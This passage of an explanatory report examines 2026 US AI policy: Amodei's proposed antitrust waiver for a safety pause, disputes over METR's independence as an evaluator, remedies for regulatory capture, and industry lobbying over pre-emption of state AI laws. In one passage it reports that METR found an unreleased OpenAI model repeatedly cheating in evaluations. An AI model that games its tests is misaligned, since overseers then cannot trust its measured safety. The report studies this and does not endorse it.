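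The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the real motive is profit, because developers are losing money on the race and want to spend less without falling behind. It compares the plan to one promoted during the Depression by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, in which trade associations would have kept prices high. It also notes that railway cartels wanted published rates so that members could not secretly undercut one another.

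The danger in the railway comparison is real. Cartels often fail because their members cheat, and evaluators inside every company could tell each developer whether the others were keeping to the agreement. But a safety pact also needs evaluators inside companies because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The comparison with Swope is weaker, because Amodei has not proposed that companies agree on prices.

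The terms of a proposed pause are better evidence of companies' motives than the fact that they ask for one. Companies acting as a cartel would want a pause that had no clear end and covered newcomers as they approached the frontier, while companies worried about safety would want a dangerous test result to start the pause and a successful repair to end it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme of the second kind. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been addressed and the models meet a safety threshold.

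Even that scheme might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the risk varies with the design. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement and faces little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still delays another's product.

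Courts might not accept safety as a defense. When an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but companies would face years of litigation, and triple damages if they lost. Amodei therefore had good reason to ask for legal help even if he didn't want to form a cartel.

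It is less clear how much help he wants. The American Conservative quotes him as asking for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The New Indian Express describes a waiver that would let companies agree on limits to the rate of progress. Permission to discuss test results is modest, but letting companies agree on how fast to improve their products would cover the central decision of a cartel.

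A speed limit would not necessarily help the leaders. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, companies behind the leaders could use their newest models in research without waiting, and would catch up sooner. If Congress instead halved every large developer's speed, a company four months behind would need eight months to match the leader's current model.

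### Can the firms slow down without permission?

David Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly and a growing lead, so they could slow down whenever they liked, without a suspension of antitrust law, a government approval process or evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. He added that caution was good business, since the companies could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers wanted predictable models. If they refused to slow down until they got the regulation they preferred, he said, he would regard the campaign as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

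Sacks is right that no law forbids a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic later did so to some extent. In November it said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. OpenAI had already paused some training in August. These decisions weaken any claim that the companies can do nothing without Congress.

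Sacks also had some reason to doubt their restraint. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR collected its data between mid-August and late October, a period that included Amodei's call for a slower pace.

But Sacks's remedy works only if the two companies are as far ahead as he says. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would be a serious setback. Townhall's own commentary on the post calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, which does not fit well with Sacks's claim of a duopoly. In a more competitive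 market, a company loses more by stopping alone, and its pause does less to slow the field.

Many of the companies' employees made this point before Amodei did. In July, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In the letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". OpenAI has allowed for this pressure in its rules. In 2025 it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

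Sacks also told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. If they followed this advice literally, they would be making an agreement between competitors that the Sherman Act may forbid. His argument holds only if each company decides on its own to slow down.

### Is METR independent?

The plan depends heavily on the evaluators, and METR is the one Amodei named. Sacks told him to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's early leaders did come from the industry. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose director, Paul Christiano, had been a researcher at OpenAI. Barnes, who took charge of the team, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The team became a separate organisation in 2023. Some of METR's staff used to work for the companies it evaluates, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR*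 (2026).

The American Conservative says part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. METR does not name Open Philanthropy among the funders on its website, but it says the list omits many others, so Open Philanthropy could still be one. METR does name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant from Tallinn of $120,000, plus a pledge of $428,000 to match other donations. The $548,000 total is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million that METR said in August 2026 it had raised in six months. Sacks is therefore right that METR has a link to an Anthropic investor, but METR could easily survive without that money.

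METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it was once less strict. An earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, says METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The post also admits that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The companies still give METR free access to their models, which it needs for its research and evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this access.

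Personal ties are harder to dismiss than the known grants. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

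METR responds by avoiding conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. It publishes a policy on them and promised that its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not make the evaluator less dependent on the company's cooperation.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later became more flexible. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Evaluators with less access than METR have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit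 reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's findings are some evidence that it is independent. It reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated in evaluations, and it published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But that estimate also supported Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed figures. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR's independence will face a harder test if it finds that Anthropic has broken one of its own safety commitments.

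Karpf worries less about METR's friendships than about its lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. He also expects the pay gap between evaluators and AI company staff to weaken the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000, and thinks an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

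Companies can ignore a voluntary evaluator. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. Sacks and Karpf both distrust evaluators that the companies choose, but Sacks wants to keep METR away from Anthropic's competitors, while Karpf wants public authorities to impose the supervision.

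### Which remedies would work?

In 2025 the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety regulation is unusually open to capture and that existing remedies fall short. Judging by the 2026 proposals, he may be right. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one. The rules would cover only a handful of companies, which would come to know their regulator well. Because a catastrophe may be unlikely in any given year, the public could take a long time to discover that the regulator was weak.

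Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, have proposed licensed private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private organisations to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed. Amodei's June essay allows for this approach, and SB 813, California's bill on recognised assessors, is a step towards it.

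Competition between regulators could also reward leniency, since developers would choose which regulator to pay. The government is supposed to prevent this by watching the results, but results are hard to judge when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 98 per cent for the strict one. The government would therefore still need its own experts to repeat some of the tests.

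A public evaluator would stop developers from choosing their inspectors. It can also have legal power to enter a company and demand documents, which answers Karpf's objection. The revolving door would remain, because government salaries are even further below the industry's. Politicians would also have more influence over a public evaluator, and might block a release to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this risk by requiring a federal judge to agree before the government blocks a model.

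Independent funding is the easiest improvement, and Anthropic supports it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company will pay Accenture to evaluate it but believes pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they inspect. If developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1 per cent levy on it would raise $100 million a year, more than METR collected in its record six months. But the money would change little if Anthropic could still choose who received it. A public body would have to assign the evaluators, and preferably move them between companies every few years.

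Felstead does not want a general exemption from antitrust law for AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pauses. The first two are easier to permit because they need not keep any product off the market. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that officials already have the tools to reassure companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say which safety agreements deserve a full hearing in court. A sensible permission would cover dangerous test results and the conditions for a pause, exclude prices and customers, and expire unless officials renewed it.

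Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that specifies when developers must stop. Companies that pause because the law requires it have not conspired with one another, so they would need no antitrust waiver for the pause itself. Legislators would also have to set the limit in public, where smaller companies could object. In his September essay, Amodei similarly calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method of pacing. The waiver is the option that most resembles a cartel, and by his account it is also less effective than regulation.

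The conservative commentator Erick Erickson prefers product liability to an approval process. In a Townhall column, he argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can afford and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. He thinks this is why Amodei asked for audits in his September essay and did not mention product liability. He warns that if Congress bases an approval process on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not."

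Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the column, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound. The column wrongly names Dustin Moskovitz as the leader of the 2021 investment in Anthropic, which Tallinn led. It also mistakenly treats the threshold as a requirement companies must meet before they may compete. In Amodei's proposals, the duties apply only to companies above the threshold.

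Anthropic has also been less consistent in avoiding liability than Erickson suggests. In 2024 it asked California to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement before one. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. He also opposed a federal law that would block most stricter state rules. Amodei took these positions after Erickson's column, and Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will show whether it supports them in practice.

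Liability has an advantage over approval because it needs no permit office that an industry could capture, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If carelessness creates a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A smaller company would have even less reason to be careful, although its model could be just as dangerous. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. Each could make the other work better. For example, an evaluator's published report would help injured people prove what a company knew before it released the model.

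## Has industry captured AI policy by keeping it weak?

By the start of December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and many of the largest technology companies had spent nearly two years trying to stop the states from writing their own. Researchers who study the industry's influence tend to worry more about corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or prevent rules that would bind them, than about rules that shut out small firms. They have plenty of evidence that companies have tried to do this, but less evidence that it has worked. The industry's most ambitious proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1.

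### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways companies influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

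Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Agenda-setting means steering what policymakers discuss and which standards and measurements they take for granted. For example, a company might present regulation as a choice between its suppliers and its customers, leaving itself out.

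Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One said developers weren't trying to protect a market because their products hadn't yet succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds, since investors now value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs $1 billion, which is still a fair point.

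Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate continues. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 had fully begun. They record what a small group of informed outsiders believed, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Agenda-setting is also hard to distinguish from useful advice. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026) that governments know so little about AI that rules written without the industry's expertise would fail.

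Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made a larger count in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They compiled 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports, then looked for those patterns in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

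Such a sample shows which methods journalists noticed when lobbyists were especially busy, but not how often companies influence policy in general or how often they try and fail. The two most common categories also don't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. A legislature can reject complaints about red tape, and a company that breaks a privacy law has not changed it. The 27 patterns are more useful as a list of things to look for than the 249 cases are as a measure of capture.

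Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety techniques can themselves help companies escape oversight. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. End-to-end encryption can help a company avoid a law. If the company cannot read its users' messages, it cannot give them to the police, which saves it the cost of dealing with police requests. Tests for dangerous capabilities can help a company change the law. The company says the science of testing is too young for firm rules, offers to test its models voluntarily and becomes the authority on what counts as an adequate test. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

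They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people, and the same techniques can lead to regulation. California and New York, for example, turned developers' voluntary safety frameworks into legal requirements. Anthropic also said in 2024 that stricter rules might soon make sense, which is hard to reconcile with wanting only to delay regulation.

The White House agreement of September 2026 fits the theory better. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and that President Trump called the pact morally binding. If Congress treats those promises as a reason not to legislate, the promises will have worked as Yew and Judge describe.

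So far, the written comments that federal agencies collect give little support to the suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies may still dominate private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

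### The campaign for pre-emption

Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, offers better evidence than interviews or articles because both the companies' requests and the results are public. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the idea of a pause on state AI laws goes back to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium". In early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the White House to override state rules. TechNet, whose members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft mentioned pre-emption in its own submission.

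That May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of Trump's tax bill. The bill offered no federal rules to replace them, so it went further than many of the companies had requested. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband money. A state that accepted any of that money and kept regulating AI risked its share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would override more than 200 state laws.

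The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* describes lobbying on behalf of Amazon and Google, and by INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members included all four companies. American Edge, which Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, bought advertisements. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the proposal really came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. This is a single account, but it fits the order of events.

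More than a hundred business groups signed a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter (2025) supporting the measure. They argued that a patchwork of state rules would "hit hardest on small businesses". Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same argument, but this measure would also have freed Microsoft and Meta from the state rules.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic broke with the rest of the industry and called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, but the margin exaggerates the opposition because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew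 they had lost.

By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing Congress and the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In a letter that November opposing pre-emption, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) quoted OpenAI as "pleased" with California's SB 53. OpenAI was praising the path the law created towards harmonisation with the federal government, so its praise did not commit it to defending a separate state law. Cruz meanwhile proposed letting companies apply for waivers from federal rules on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups.

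### From the executive order to the new Congress

Republicans next tried to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill. When that failed too, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot itself override a state law.

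The technology industry welcomed the order. In January 2026 the free-market group Americans for Prosperity organised a letter asking Congress for temporary pre-emption. Its signatories included NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association and Build American AI, an affiliate of the super PAC network Leading the Future. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), again argued on behalf of start-ups and small businesses.

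Trump had his own reasons for the order. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports his complaint that some states were putting "DEI ideology" into AI models and his belief that AI investment was driving the economy. An administration with those views might have attacked state laws even if no company had asked it to.

The White House helped stop at least one state bill. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Nothing public shows that a company requested the letter, so any claim of capture would have to rest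 on the administration's general closeness to the industry.

Elon Musk's xAI openly fought Colorado's 2024 AI Act by suing over it, and the Justice Department also sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits gave Colorado's legislators a strong reason to rewrite the Act, though they may have had other reasons too.

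Congress took up pre-emption again in June 2026, this time with federal duties for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft that would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO union federation attacked the pre-emption, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

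After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes praise from safety and policy groups but none from a large developer.

The midterms moved the bill further from what the industry wanted. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. No pre-emption statute has passed, so the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois stand.

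### What the lobbying money shows

Federal disclosures give several lobbying totals. The figures below come from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a summary of Financial Times reporting in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and Infobae.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
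|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Almost $130 million | Payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work | Bloomberg Government |
| 2025 | Amazon $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million | Each company's lobbying on all subjects | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| January–June 2026 | Anthropic $3.5 million, OpenAI $2.2 million | The same | PYMNTS |
| July–September 2026 | Nvidia $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million | The same | Infobae |

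The last row adds up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports its spending under a tax-law definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law.

The table shows that Anthropic has outspent OpenAI throughout 2026, and for much of that time Anthropic was asking for stricter federal rules. That does not fit what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae, which was that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The companies also lobby on many other subjects. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's lists copyright and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to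 UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

The totals are better evidence of access. Fortune (2026) reports that six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them. A small non-profit cannot meet legislators nearly as often, whatever either side is asking for.

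### Rules the industry failed to stop

Companies have lost too often to have captured AI policy completely, so counting their lobbyists overstates their influence. CCIA testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. He signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois passed its audit law over the objections of three trade associations, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025. Counting those laws understates the industry's influence, because many have little to do with frontier models and a law can pass after companies have removed its main duties, as New York's did when it lost its audits.

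The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In October it sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered promotional material too. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The FTC could do this without a new AI law because it already has power over unfair and deceptive practices.

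An agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to have started such an inquiry, though it has not yet led to any penalty. The FTC has also helped the industry. In July it proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original AI Act. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Companies might gain from one FTC decision and suffer from another, so a general verdict on the agency would be misleading.

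The campaign for pre-emption clearly shows intent by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the companies put their requests in writing. Its effect is much less clear, because the companies lost in Congress but the executive order and the lawsuits have weakened or deterred some state laws. It is hardest to show that the public lost something. Hendrix cites a 2026 survey in which 65 per cent of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Policy therefore differs from public opinion, but voters can be wrong about what would protect them. Someone who alleges corrosive capture should be able to name a harm that a missing rule would probably have prevented.

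### How a company can want both

A company can try to weaken the rules that bind it and also seek hard conditions for its competitors. Let c be what a rule costs the company, R what it costs the company's rivals, and g the share of the rivals' loss that the company gains as profit. The rule changes the company's profit by

gR − c

Suppose g is 0.2, so that the company gains 20 cents from every dollar its rivals lose. These figures are invented.

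| Rule | Cost to the company | Cost to its rivals | Change in the company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests for every developer | $10 million | $10 million | −$8 million |
| The same tests, once the company already runs most of them | $1 million | $10 million | +$1 million |
| A ban on a foreign competitor's models | 0 | $50 million | +$10 million |

A company in this position would oppose the first rule and lobby for the third. It might also come to support the tests it once opposed, even though the law had not changed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which matches the second row.

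OpenAI (2025) asked the White House in March 2025 to ban some Chinese-made models and to form a partnership with American developers, including itself, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models, and the document named SB 1047 as an example. The proposed ban resembles an entry barrier, while the request for a voluntary partnership with exemptions fits corrosive capture.

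### What would tell the two apart?

The amendments that companies request are one guide, and what happens after a law takes effect is another.

| Evidence | If companies want an entry barrier | If companies want weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about coverage | Lower thresholds and fewer exemptions | Higher thresholds and more exemptions |
| Requests about duties | Detailed duties that they already meet | Voluntary commitments, longer deadlines and smaller fines |
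| The regulator's budget | Enough staff to police newcomers | Too few staff to inspect anyone |
| Enforcement | Cases mostly against newcomers | Few cases against anybody |
| The market afterwards | Fewer new frontier developers and higher profits for the leaders | No change that the law can explain |

Any one of these signs could mislead. A regulator may be understaffed because the legislature is short of money, and profits may rise because demand does. Several signs together would be much more convincing, especially if companies had asked for the clauses that produced them.

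The dispute over floor pre-emption will provide some of this evidence in 2027. Companies that want weak rules should oppose Trahan's floor, because it would leave stricter state laws in force. But companies that only want one set of rules would oppose it too, because they would still face different requirements in different states. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says the real motive is to have one set of rules. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he told a panel on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

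On the same panel, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress identify the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. Such a law would give companies a common standard without weakening any state's rules. Companies that mainly want uniformity should be willing to support it, including its audit requirements, while those that mainly want weak rules would still ask Congress for a lower standard.
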